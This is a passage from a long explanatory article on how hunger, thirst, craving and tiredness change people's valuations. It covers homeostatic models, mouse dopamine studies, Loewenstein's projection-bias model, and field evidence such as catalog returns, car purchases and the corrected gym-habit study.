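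The researchers then recorded from individual dopamine neurons. In hungry mice, 72% of the neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice 62% did. The neurons generally responded more strongly to the tone that matched the mouse's need. When the researchers activated the hunger cells in mice that had eaten, the average response to the food tone rose to 2.5 times its previous size, but the response to the water tone did not reliably change.

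Separate circuits for different needs therefore do not by themselves show separate valuations. Hunger and thirst signals can start in different places and still adjust the responses of the same neurons, as one would expect if a single valuation took both as inputs. But those neurons might instead relay the output of separate valuations. Mamaligas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which food and water activated largely different dopamine neurons after the animal had swallowed them.

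### When needs compete

Keramati and Gutkin's formula can also make one need reduce the value of satisfying another. For several needs at once, they raise each distance to a power n, add the results together and take the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, an animal with only one need has the same squared distance as before. Suppose that the animal at level 4 is also 8 units short of water:

- **D before the meal:** √(6⁴ + 8⁴) = 73.4
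- **D after the meal:** √(3⁴ + 8⁴) = 64.6

Thirst cuts the value of the meal from 27 to 8.8, while a drink of 3 units would be worth 29.6. This suppression comes from the particular formula, not from the idea of a set point. If the formula simply added the two squared distances, the meal would still be worth 27. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) likewise lists suppression as a property of only some distance measures.

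There is evidence that needs suppress each other in animals. Keramati and Gutkin cite findings that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. *Hunger May Be More Motivating Than Thirst, Anxiety or Fear* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes an experiment by Burnett and colleagues in which thirsty mice ate more and drank less when the researchers also made them hungry, by withholding food or activating their hunger cells. Hungry mice also took more risks with predators.

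However, a mouse cannot eat and drink at the same time, so it may drink less because it is busy eating. The dopamine recordings are a more direct test of whether hunger lowers the value of other things, but their results conflict. Mamaligas and colleagues found no reliable fall in the dopamine response to a cue for water, while Bacharach and colleagues found that activating hunger cells reduced the dopamine response to cocaine.

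Fear also suppresses hunger. De Araujo Salgado and colleagues (2023), in *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks*, found that a predator's presence made hunger cells in mice less active and reduced feeding, by an amount that depended on the level of threat. Greater need for food pushed the mice back towards eating. Part of the mechanism may lie in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region that helps regulate emotional responses. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation*, from Henning Fenselau's team, reports that a chemical released by hunger cells helps feeding take priority in this region, and The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes how hunger signals grow stronger while anxiety signals grow weaker.

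Hunger can override some kinds of pain but not others, which a fixed ranking of needs cannot explain. According to The Transmitter, Nicholas Betley's team found that hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw, but reacted as usual to brief pain from heat or pressure. Brief pain also suppressed their appetite. Betley suspects that fear works similarly, so a hungry animal may ignore a predator's lingering scent but not an immediate attack.

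### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

In the example above, an animal that always took the more rewarding option would alternate between drinking and eating, because each mouthful reduces one need and leaves the other as the more pressing. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested what mice do in this situation. They deprived 15 mice of both food and water and placed two spouts within equal reach, one for liquid food and one for water. Each time a particular smell signalled that a reward was available, the mouse received the contents of whichever spout it licked first.

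The mice chose food many times in a row, suddenly switched to water for a long run, and later switched back. Even when their hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. Their last choice predicted the next one better than their levels of hunger and thirst did.

The comparison may slightly understate the influence of hunger and thirst. Richman and colleagues could not measure either directly, so they inferred them from how much food and water each mouse went on to consume before it stopped, and an imprecise measure makes an influence look weaker. But need alone can't easily explain the long runs of the same choice, since each reward should make the mouse a little less inclined to repeat it.

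Similarly, when the researchers stimulated thirst cells for ten seconds in mice that were hungry but not thirsty, the mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. When they switched, they tended to keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

Recordings from across the brain suggest why. In the second before the smell arrived, when the mouse could not know that a choice was coming, about a fifth of the neurons already carried information about what it would choose. Richman and colleagues compare the brain's activity to a ball in a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow, thirst deepens the water hollow, and random jostling occasionally knocks the ball from one to the other. The model correctly predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait, even if its needs had not changed.

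If s in u(c,s) includes only hunger and thirst levels, the function cannot fully determine what these mice choose. The state s would also have to include the goal the mouse is already pursuing. Hunger and thirst levels may still influence how long a mouse pursues each goal, but something else keeps it pursuing that goal.

### How far this applies to people

The findings on the salt reversal, the artificial activation of hunger cells and the long runs of eating and drinking all come from rats and mice. In people, the best-supported claim is that a state raises the value of things connected with it more than the value of other things. Besides the bidding experiments, Bacharach and colleagues cite studies in which fasting increased people's behavioural and brain responses to food.

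Brain scans also give some support to the idea that valuation is partly shared. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses* (2026) reports that when people judged foods while hungry and while full, desirable foods activated regions in the middle of the frontal lobes that also responded to abstract things they judged desirable. The researchers warn that this overlap does not mean the mechanisms are identical. A scan averages the activity of many neurons, so two separate groups of cells in the same region would look the same as one.

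There is less human evidence that wanting one thing reduces the desire for others. Craving did not lower the methadone patients' bids for goods unrelated to drugs, though few of those goods would have met an urgent need.

Hunger and addiction in humans may also differ in how far wanting separates from liking. In Fisher and Rangel's experiment, wanting a snack and expecting to enjoy it rose and fell together. The methadone patients' bids are closer to what κ describes, in which a cue can trigger stronger wanting while the person's opinion of the reward stays the same.

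## The projection-bias model and how large the error is

The formulas in the previous section describe how a state changes the value of an option. Loewenstein and colleagues published a formula in 2003 for the mistakes people make about such changes. It works with any state-dependent utility function u(c,s), whatever the biology behind it.

### A weighted average of present and future tastes

Suppose a person is now in state s′ and wants to know what consuming c will be worth to her later, in state s. The correct answer is u(c,s). In the model, her forecast is:

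forecast = (1 − α) × u(c,s) + α × u(c,s′)

Alpha (α) is the weight she wrongly gives to her present tastes. It is unrelated to the exponent α in Konova and colleagues' model of craving. If alpha is 0, her forecast is correct. If alpha is 1, she expects to want later exactly what she wants now. If alpha is between 0 and 1, she knows which way her tastes will change but underestimates how much.

In the burger example from the opening section, the shopper values a burger at $5 when she is hungry and $1 when she is full. Her guess of $2 after lunch implies an alpha of 0.75, because 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. With an alpha of 0.4, she would have guessed $3.40. If she were hungry and predicting a burger's value to her when full, an alpha of 0.4 would give a forecast of $2.60 instead of $1.

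Apart from her biased forecasts, the person in the model is rational. She chooses the plan that looks best given her forecasts, and when her state changes she makes new forecasts and chooses again. She does not know that her forecasts are biased. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that a real shopper may know she buys too much when hungry and still do it on each trip, but they leave such self-knowledge out of the model.

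They also assume that she correctly foresees how hungry she will be and mispredicts only how hunger will change her tastes. Someone who underestimated how hungry she would get would make much the same choices, so choice data alone will rarely show which mistake she is making.

A person's state can also include how used they are to something. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who were not on dialysis guessed that life on it would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. In the model, healthy people make the same error about dialysis that full people make about tonight's dinner, even though the first group overestimates the effect of dialysis and the second underestimates the effect of hunger. Both use their current tastes to predict how they will feel later, when they have adapted to dialysis or become hungry again.

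A single alpha for every state is clearly too simple. It would mean that someone who has never taken cocaine can imagine craving it as well as she can imagine being thirsty, and Loewenstein and colleagues reject this as a general description. Alpha may also vary within one state. In the ice-water experiment, for example, only the distracted participants became more willing after a week.

### Alpha from the snack table

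The Amsterdam experiment allows a rough estimate of the error. If people showed their true tastes when their current hunger matched their future hunger, the state effect was 52 percentage points (78% against 26%).

- **Full people choosing for a hungry moment** fell 22 points short, so their alpha is 22/52, or about 0.42.
- **Hungry people choosing for a full moment** overshot by 16 points, so their alpha is 16/52, or about 0.31.

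People seem to give their present appetite between a third and two fifths of the weight in their forecasts. With only 50 people in each group, the margin of error on each estimate is about ±0.3, so the difference between the two alphas is not evidence that full people forecast worse than hungry people.

The calculation treats percentages as though they were utilities, which is not quite right. The percentages count only people whose error was big enough to change their choice, and that number depends on how many people were close to undecided. Suppose the burger costs $3 and will be worth $5 to a person this evening. If she is full now and has an alpha of 0.4, she forecasts that it will be worth $3.40. She still orders it, so her $1.60 error does not show in her choice. If the burger cost $4, the same error would make her turn it down.

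Converting the shares to log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, changes the two alphas to 0.44 and 0.31. The choice of scale therefore makes little difference here.

The assumption about true tastes matters more. When everyone chose again on the day, 90% of hungry people and 76% of full people took an unhealthy snack. If these are the true tastes, projection bias alone can't explain the plans. Any alpha from 0 to 1 predicts a figure between 76% and 90%, but only 42% of hungry people had planned on an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full. The model must also include impatience. An alpha of 0.3 or 0.4 then describes how much people's plans depended on their appetite when they made them, not how far the plans were from what they ended up eating.

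Loewenstein and colleagues report an experiment that avoids the problem with percentages by using prices. Some people received a coffee mug and others did not. Owners wanted an average of $6.37 to sell their mug, while non-owners would pay $1.85 for one. Each group then guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners guessed $4.39, so both groups' guesses were too close to their own price by nearly half of the $4.52 difference.

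The Spanish cheese auction also measured everything the calculation needs, which makes three experiments that can be compared:

| Experiment | Alpha of people who currently value the item less | Alpha of people who currently value it more |
|---|---|---|
| Snacks in Amsterdam | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Cheese in Spain | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Mugs | 0.44 | 0.46 |

All six figures fall between roughly a quarter and a half. The mug prices are guesses about other people, but people make a similar mistake about themselves. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, students at Carnegie Mellon predicted that they would sell a mug for $3.73 once they owned it, but they asked for $5.40 when they did.

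The experiments on heroin patients and smokers cannot be added to the table. Satisfied patients undervalued a future dose by about $25, but the researchers did not ask how much these patients would value a dose if they were going to stay satisfied. Without that figure, we cannot tell what share of the state effect the $25 represents.

### Why bad purchases outnumber missed ones

With an alpha of 0.4, people would overvalue things on some days and undervalue them on others. Loewenstein and colleagues show that for durable goods these errors do not cancel out.

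For example, a shopper might see a tent that will last for 100 days of use. A day with the tent is worth $3 to her when she feels keen on camping and $1 when she doesn't. She feels keen half the time, so the tent is really worth $200. With an alpha of 0.4, she values it at $240 if she is keen when she sees it, and at $160 if she isn't.

| Price | Should she buy it? | If she is keen that day | If she isn't |
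|---|---|---|---|
| $220 | No | Buys it | Leaves it |
| $180 | Yes | Buys it | Leaves it |

If she visits the shop only once, she is as likely to pass up a tent she should buy at $180 as to buy one she shouldn't at $220. If she goes five times, and her mood on each visit is independent of the others, the chance that she feels keen at least once is 97%. The extra visits help her at $180, because she can still buy the tent she passed up earlier, but they hurt her at $220, because she needs to feel keen only once to buy a tent she shouldn't.

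Impatience, the usual explanation for impulse buying, works well for crisps, which people eat straight away, but not for tents. A shopper pays for a tent today and gets nearly all the benefit later, so if anything an impatient person should buy too few of them.

The model also explains some common sales practices and consumer laws. Sellers gain by exciting customers and making it easy to pay before the excitement fades, and by selling season tickets to people who came for a single visit. Laws in many places limit these gains by giving customers a few days to cancel certain purchases. If the tent buyer can return the tent on a day when she values it at $160, she gets her $220 back, and the shop has less reason to excite her.

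### Plans that shrink as the day goes on

Projection bias also makes people abandon plans even when they have learned nothing new. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, gives the example of Anna, a student with an exam tomorrow. Every hour of study is worth 3 units to her. Studying gets more unpleasant as she tires, and this unpleasantness is 1 unit per hour after one hour, 2 after two hours, and so on. Her alpha is 0.5, so she expects her future tiredness to be halfway between its true level and her current tiredness.

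| Hours already studied | Total hours she plans to study |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |

A student feels fresh in the morning and plans to study for six hours. She shortens her plan as she works and stops after three. Three hours is the right amount, because studying longer would take more effort than it was worth. Her forecast was wrong all day, but it did her no harm because she could revise it.

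She would have been worse off if she had promised a friend that morning to study for the full six hours. The effort of studying for six hours would cancel out all 18 units of benefit, whereas stopping after three leaves her 4.5 units better off. By contrast, an impatient student who plans six hours and gives up after three would often be better off if somebody had held her to the plan. Commitment helps when the plan is better than what the person would otherwise do, but someone with projection bias who plans in a cold state may commit herself to a mistake.

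The outcome is worse when a task brings no reward until it is finished. In Kaufmann's next example, a student has a college application that will take six hours and 18 units of effort. In the morning she expects it to take only 9 units. If the application is worth 11 units to her, she starts, but within an hour she expects the remaining work to take more than 11, so she gives up and gets nothing for the work she has done. If the application is worth 12, the effort she expects to remain never exceeds the reward. She therefore finishes and ends up 6 units worse off than if she had never begun, which is a bigger loss than when the reward was 11.

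Kaufmann also shows that a person with this bias spends too long on whatever she does first. For example, she answers emails until lunch because she expects to have plenty of energy left for the important task in the afternoon.

Over years, habits can have the same effect as tiredness. As people's standard of living rises, they get used to it more than they expected and save less than they planned. Impatience also predicts this, but Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the two explanations predict different behavior when people are getting poorer. Someone with projection bias should then save more than she planned, because she adapts to a cheaper life more easily than she expected, while an impatient person should still save less than planned.

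They also cite a survey of American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 68% expected to be smoking and 80% were. The light smokers made the larger error, as one would expect of people who have not yet felt the craving. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence about willpower could also explain the error, and the heavy smokers' error suggests that it explains some of it.

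### Coats and cars

The weather changes what thousands of shoppers want without researchers having to intervene. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, used records of orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. When the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the customer was 3.95 percent more likely to return the item.

The effect is modest. If customers normally returned 15% of such items, an increase of that proportion would raise the rate to about 15.6%. But many people who overvalue a coat will keep it anyway, because returning it is a nuisance or it is still worth the price. A small increase in returns could therefore reflect quite a large error in valuation.

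The data on returns make this study persuasive. If a cold day simply taught people something useful, such as that last year's coat is no longer warm enough, people who ordered on cold days should be more likely to keep what they bought. Impatience is also a poor explanation, since clothes ordered from a catalogue don't arrive in time to keep the buyer warm that day.

Two other explanations remain possible. One is salience, meaning that people give too much weight to whatever stands out at the time. A shopper may notice a coat's warmth on a freezing day and its bulk on a mild one. She might make this mistake without misjudging her future tastes. The other is that some customers order a coat hoping that the cold spell will last, and sensibly return it if the weather improves before it arrives.

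Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, looked for the same pattern in more than 40 million vehicle sales. The weather when people bought a vehicle affected whether they chose a convertible or a four-wheel drive. Cars last for years and most owners drive them in every season, so the weather on the day of purchase should hardly matter.

Cars are a better test than coats in one way, because people don't buy a convertible just to get through a warm spell. But it is harder to rule out learning as an explanation for car purchases. A test drive with the roof down is much more informative in June than in January, so a buyer already considering a convertible may wait for good weather to try one. Impatience is also a more plausible explanation for car purchases than for catalogue orders, since the buyer can enjoy the sunshine on the drive home.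 Salience could explain the results as well as projection bias does, and Busse and colleagues name it as one of the biases that could affect such purchases.

Separating salience from projection bias would require changing what shoppers notice without changing how they feel. For instance, one group could shop for coats in a cold room and another in a warm room with pictures of a blizzard. If the pictures increased coat purchases as much as the cold did, salience would be the simpler explanation.

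### The gym habit that wasn't there

*Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (Acland and Levy, 2014) was for several years among the main pieces of field evidence that people fail to foresee their own habits. In the experiment, Acland and Levy recruited 120 Berkeley students and staff who did not exercise regularly. They paid everyone $25 to visit the gym once, and offered half of them another $100 to go twice a week for the next month.

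Before and after that month, participants predicted how often they would go in later weeks. To give them a reason to answer carefully, the researchers asked how much they would pay for a coupon that paid, for example, $2 for each visit in a particular week. Someone who values that coupon at $6 presumably expects to go about three times.

Acland and Levy reported that the people they had paid to go to the gym made 0.19 more visits a week than the control group after the payments stopped, and that these people had not expected to. Both groups lowered their forecasts over the month, but the paid group lowered theirs by 0.42 visits a week less, as though they had unexpectedly come to like the gym.

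März (2019), in *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that the original paper's central result rested on misreported statistics. The correct estimates do not confirm that anyone formed a habit, and people who expected no habit and formed none forecast correctly. The experiment should therefore not count as evidence of projection bias.

März's correction leaves the study's most striking numbers intact. Before the paid month, participants predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they made, and after it they still predicted two to four times as many. Acland and Levy attribute this to people not realising how impatient they will be when it is time to exercise.

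Projection bias might contribute too. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people join gyms in a burst of enthusiasm and expect it to last. They cite a study of three health clubs in New England, where members on a monthly contract paid an average of $17 per visit when they could have paid $10. But neither study varied how enthusiastic people were when they made their plans, so neither shows how much of the error comes from enthusiasm and how much from impatience.

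There is better evidence about social media use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomized experiment and found that temporary payments to cut down had lasting effects, as one would expect if social media is habit-forming. Participants seemed to take little account of habit formation when they planned their use. In the projection-bias model, someone who ignores it completely has an alpha of 1.

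The experiment also let people limit their own future screen time. Many set limits that substantially reduced their use, which suggests that they had trouble with self-control and partly knew it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. Because the payments tested for habit and the limits tested for self-control, the experiment could show that both were at work, which the gym experiment could not.

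Data on household spending are much less informative about habits. A person with an alpha of 1 plans as if she will never get used to anything, so her plans look like those of someone who forms no habits. Loewenstein and colleagues use this to explain why a study of household food spending found no sign of habit formation. They may be right, but their model is compatible with finding habits and with not finding them, so neither result supports it much.

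### Choosing work while tired

The cleanest way to rule out impatience is to change a person's state while keeping the date of the consequences fixed. Augenblick and Rabin did this with boredom and fatigue in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019). Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates.

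The experiment measured impatience and projection bias in the same people:

- **Impatience:** Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any future date. This corresponds to a beta of 0.83, where 1 means no special weight on the present.
- **Awareness of impatience:** Their predictions of how much immediate work they would choose suggested that they understood only 9–18% of this tendency.
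- **Projection bias:** They wanted to do 4–12% fewer tasks when they had just been working.

Being tired tonight gives someone no extra reason to be impatient about next Thursday's work, so if tiredness makes her sign up for less of it, impatience cannot be the cause. Learning could explain the effect in the first week, when people who have just done some transcription know better than others how dull it is. This becomes less plausible in later weeks, when everybody knows the task well. Salience remains a possible explanation, because people who have just done the task can recall its tedium more easily.

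Converting the 4–12% into an alpha requires knowing how much tiredness at the time of the work reduces the amount people want to do. If the true reduction is 20%, the results imply an alpha between 0.2 and 0.6, close to the range for snacks, cheese and mugs. If it is 40%, they imply an alpha between 0.1 and 0.3.

In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) had people guess how willing strangers were to work. Impatience has no role here either, because the guess does not change how much work the guesser has to do. People projected their own tiredness onto the workers even though the workers were obviously in a different state.

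The relative size of projection bias and impatience is still uncertain because estimates of impatience depend heavily on the method. In most experiments on effort, each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) found a beta of 0.895 with a 10% chance, which is typical of such studies. When participants knew they would have to do the work they chose, beta fell to 0.281, which means that they gave future effort little more than a quarter of the weight of effort today. Augenblick and Rabin's two effects look similar in size, but impatience may be far stronger when the work is certain. Researchers could test whether projection bias is also stronger in that case by giving tired and rested people a choice about next week's work that is sure to take effect.

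## Why the forecasts go wrong

Alpha measures the size of a forecasting error but does not explain it. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and each suggests a different remedy. Someone who can't recall how hunger feels might forecast better if she planned her meals while hungry. Someone who overrates a drink because she first tried it when thirsty would need to try it again after a glass of water.

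### Remembering a feeling without having it

People can remember that they were in pain without feeling it again. Loewenstein suspected that memory for visceral factors generally works this way, so that people can recall the circumstances, and even how bad it was, but can't bring back the sensation that made them act as they did. This would help explain why the distracted participants in the ice-water experiment grew more willing after a week.

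In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006), Loran Nordgren, Joop van der Pligt and Frenk van Harreveld asked people to explain past behaviour. People who were tired when they gave their explanations attributed the behaviour mainly to visceral factors such as tiredness. Rested people gave those factors too little weight and favoured other explanations, such as the person's character. Telling participants to correct for their present state did not help.

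How people explain their behavior affects what they do next. A woman who thinks she ate a whole cake because she is greedy may resolve to try harder next time, whereas she might have planned to eat lunch if she had blamed her hunger.

Poor memory can't be the whole cause, because people made the same error about a stranger's behaviour, and they had no memory of the stranger's tiredness. They may have drawn on memories of their own tiredness, but applying those to someone else takes imagination as well as memory. Tired people may also have exaggerated the effect of tiredness because it makes a good excuse. Participants who blamed a visceral factor for a poor performance were more satisfied with it.

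### Starting from the present

In *Changing Places*, Van Boven, Loewenstein, Dunning and Nordgren propose that people judge someone else's reaction in two steps. They first imagine themselves in the situation, such as being lost in the mountains without water, and predict how they would react. They then adjust that prediction for any differences they see between themselves and the other person. A hot-cold empathy gap causes errors in the first step, because a person who is comfortable finds it hard to imagine being desperately thirsty. The second step can add another error if the adjustment is too small.

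Van Boven and Loewenstein's (2003) gym experiment with the lost hikers fits this account. Exercise shifted people's predictions about the hikers and about themselves by the same amount, 31 percentage points, as expected if people work out how the hikers feel by imagining themselves there. The two might also move together because people like to give consistent answers. According to *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* (Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), people who had exercised also mentioned thirst, but not hunger, more often when they described the hikers' feelings. Exercise therefore did more than make the hikers' situation seem worse in general.

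People do not imagine themselves in everyone's place. MindBlog's *We don't project our visceral states* (2012) describes two experiments. People who were outside in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst did. Both errors disappeared when the other person held opposing political views. Participants probably didn't imagine themselves in the place of people they saw as unlike themselves. They are unlikely to have done so and then adjusted for the differences by exactly the right amount in both experiments. Their judgments were not necessarily more accurate, since a freezing person who ignores her own discomfort may underestimate how cold a political opponent is.

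Forecasts about oneself may involve a similar adjustment. In the laboratory part of *The Future Is Now*, Gilbert, Gill and Wilson asked people how much they would enjoy a food at a particular time the next day. People who could concentrate took the time of day into account, while those distracted by a second task relied on how hungry they were at that moment. This suggests that people first imagine eating the food now and then correct for the time, which takes effort. But in the Amsterdam study, present hunger affected people's choices even without a distraction, so concentration does not always remove the error.

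### Thirst and tomorrow's pretzels

An experiment originally designed for children gives weaker support. Most young children prefer pretzels to water. After eating salty pretzels, about 60% of them say they would rather have water tomorrow. Once they have had a drink, they go back to choosing pretzels for tomorrow, so they weren't just tired of pretzels.

Kramer and colleagues reported in 2016 that adults do the same. Of 33 thirsty adults, 21% chose pretzels for the next day, compared with 66% of 32 adults who answered after a lecture and had not eaten any pretzels. But the researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random, and one group was in a laboratory and the other in a lecture hall.

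Mazachowsky and colleagues fixed both problems and tested 198 students. Of those who had eaten pretzels, 20% chose pretzels for tomorrow, compared with 21% of those who had not. With samples of this size, a true difference of more than about 12 points is unlikely, so the 45-point difference in the earlier study probably came mostly from something other than thirst. The order in which the experimenter named the options mattered more than the pretzels did, with 86% of students choosing water when it was named first and 73.5% when it was named second.

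Students who were thirstier were more likely to choose water, whichever group they were in. That could be projection, but people who are often thirsty may also have good reason to expect to want water tomorrow. The experiment shows that this task is poor evidence for the simulation account in adults, but it does not refute the account, because a few salty pretzels are a mild treatment and the choice was only pretend.

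### Imagining an unpleasant meal

If imagining a feeling produces only a faint version of it, people should pay more to avoid something disgusting when they might really have to go through with it than when the choice is hypothetical. Min Kang and Colin Camerer tested this in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*. They put 27 people in a brain scanner and showed them pictures of 50 foods, such as pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi. For each food, participants bid between $0 and $4 for the right not to eat it. The computer would pick one food and a random price. Participants who had bid at least that price would pay it and be excused, while the rest would eat two or three spoonfuls.

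In the first round, participants only imagined that these rules applied. When the rules became real in the second round, the average bid rose from $1.63 to $1.92.

People usually overstate what they would pay when no money will change hands, and that error alone would have made the imaginary bids higher than the real ones. The real bids were higher, so Kang and Camerer conclude that people underestimated their disgust by more than they underestimated how much they would mind paying.

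However, the imaginary round always came first, so seeing the foods a second time may have contributed to the increase. Kang and Camerer reply that real and imaginary bids differed whichever came first in their earlier research, but that research was about products people wanted.

The brain scans are harder to interpret. Activity in the amygdala and insula, regions that respond to threat and disgust among other things, varied more closely with the size of people's bids to avoid eating a food when the choice was real. But in real choices the response was stronger for the less disgusting foods, which people had bid little to avoid. The researchers suggest that a low bid made people expect to have to eat the food. If so, the bid caused the response, and the response can't explain why real bids were higher.

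### Crediting the drink for the thirst

People can remember an experience vividly and still draw the wrong lesson from it. *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* (Haggag, Pope and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "attribution bias" for the mistake people make when they judge a product by how much they enjoyed it without allowing enough for the state they were in at the time.

In the main experiment, which Kareem Haggag described on a Charles Schwab podcast, researchers gave some participants three cups of water and others half a cup, then had everyone mix and drink an unfamiliar orange drink. The thirsty group enjoyed it more simply because they were thirsty at the time. In an unexpected survey a few days later, that group also said they were more likely to make the drink again. Their earlier thirst still influenced their opinion of the drink, long after it had passed.

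This differs from projection bias because a past state causes the error. Two people who are equally thirsty today and planning for the same afternoon can make different forecasts because one of them was thirstier when she first tried the drink. Researchers who record only people's present and future states would miss this effect.

The same article reports that good weather on visitors' last trip to a theme park made them more likely to say they would return and to actually return. One university's index lists the article as retracted, but EconPapers does not. The retraction label may belong to a duplicate, since the article also appears under a second identifier.

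A separate study concerns a much more important decision, the choice of a college major. The US Military Academy at West Point assigns first-year students to class times roughly at random, so students in early classes should not differ from the rest. UCLA Anderson Review's *Lifelong Decisions Based on a Momentary Mood* reports data on more than 18,000 students between 2001 and 2017. Students who took a required course at 7:30 a.m. were about 10% less likely to major in that subject. For example, if 5% of students would normally choose chemistry, about 4.5% of those with the early class would. Each additional class that students had immediately before a required course reduced their chance of majoring in that subject by about 12%.

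Haggag and his co-authors argue that students mistake their tiredness for dislike of the subject. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for grades, which makes it less likely that tired students learn less and sensibly avoid a subject they are bad at. Sleepy students may also never pay enough attention to become interested, and this is harder to rule out. They would then be right that the subject doesn't interest them, even if it might have in a later class.

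People can also make this kind of mistake about feelings that are not visceral factors. In *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, participants tried one of two unfamiliar tasks. Some knew in advance which task they would get, while others had it decided by chance. Their answers hours later about working on the task again showed that they had blamed or credited the task itself for their surprise.

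### Confidence in self-control

A person might foresee a craving accurately and still overestimate her ability to resist it. In *The Restraint Bias* (2009), Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt argue that people in a cold state make this mistake and expose themselves to more temptation as a result.

In one experiment, people entering or leaving a university cafeteria chose a snack to take away. Anyone who brought it back uneaten a week later would receive a few euros and keep the snack. People who had just eaten chose more tempting snacks than hungry people did, and were less likely to bring them back and collect the money.

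In another experiment, the researchers gave smokers a fake test and randomly told each one that they had either high or low self-control. The smokers then tried to watch a film about cigarettes and coffee without smoking. They could earn more by choosing a harder version of the task, such as holding an unlit cigarette instead of leaving it in another room. Those who believed they had high self-control chose harder versions and were more likely to smoke.

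The random assignment makes this good evidence that confidence can lead people into temptation. But the researchers changed the smokers' beliefs, not their craving, so only the snack experiment connects overconfidence with being in a cold state. Confidence might even help a smoker who is already holding a cigarette. To find out, the researchers would have had to assign the level of temptation at random too.

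The researchers also followed people who had recently quit smoking. Those who were more confident about resisting temptation were more likely to have relapsed several months later. This finding is only a correlation, and the experiments were small.

### What reduces the error

Experience alone does little to improve forecasts, as the errors about hunger and labour pain suggest. Mazachowsky and colleagues note that children's choices in the pretzel task do not improve between the ages of 3 and 13. Experience does correct ignorance, such as not knowing how ice water feels. But repeating an experience won't necessarily improve people's forecasts if they can't bring the feeling back, or if they credit a drink with enjoyment that came from being thirsty.

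General warnings have not worked well either. Telling people to correct for their present state failed in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, perhaps because a person who knows she is biased still doesn't know by how much. A shopping list seems to work better, since a hungry shopper can follow specific choices she made earlier without having to estimate how her hunger is affecting her.

The most promising method is to make the decision in the same state in which its consequences will arrive. It worked for the smokers who set their price while craving a cigarette. Satisfying a need can help as much as provoking one. Someone deciding what they will eat after a large lunch should decide when full, because a hungry person would order too much. *Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017) found that people whom researchers had made thirsty and not allowed to drink projected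 more thirst onto others.

A waiting period of a few days helps someone like the tent buyer, but it could do harm when a person has just felt something she will have to face again, such as ice water, because her memory of it may fade.

A chance to reconsider does not always change decisions in the expected direction. Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018), in *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking*, asked 137 people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries that they would play four weeks later. On the day, participants could choose again. The researchers expected them to become more cautious. Participants did report more negative feelings than on the first visit, but they took more risks, choosing the riskier lottery an average of 11.2 times out of 20, up from 10.2. Practice does not seem to be the reason, because another 85 people who chose twice in one session showed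 no significant change. Nearly all of the increase came from men.

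## One utility function that takes the state as an input

So far, u(c,s) has been a convenient way to record how people's choices change with their state. Many economists take it more literally. They think a person has one fixed set of tastes, which respond to circumstances such as hunger or craving. In their view, someone who eats more when hungry has the same tastes as before, as does someone who buys an umbrella when it rains.

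### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Stigler and Becker (1977) made the classic case for fixed tastes in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They thought that economists who explain a change in behaviour by a change in tastes should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

To make this work, Stigler and Becker widened the meaning of "price". In their account, people combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they really want. A music lover, for example, produces appreciation of music from hours of listening and from what she has learned by listening before. Experience makes each hour more productive, so the price of appreciation falls and she consumes more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall had said that hearing good music strengthens a person's taste for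 it, but Stigler and Becker held that the taste stays the same and only the price changes.

Heroin works the other way round. The user wants euphoria, and past use reduces how much of it she gets from a dose. Suppose a dose costs $20 and at first gives her 10 units of euphoria, at $2 a unit. Later it gives her only 4 units, so the price rises to $5 a unit. If she cuts back from 10 units to 8, she now needs two doses instead of one. Her heroin use has doubled, although she gets less euphoria and her taste for it hasn't changed.

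Stigler and Becker's argument extends easily to hunger, though they did not discuss it. A sandwich gives a hungry person more relief for the same price, so each unit of relief costs her less. In the homeostatic formula, a meal's value depends on how far it moves the body towards its set point, so here too the rule stays fixed while the body changes.

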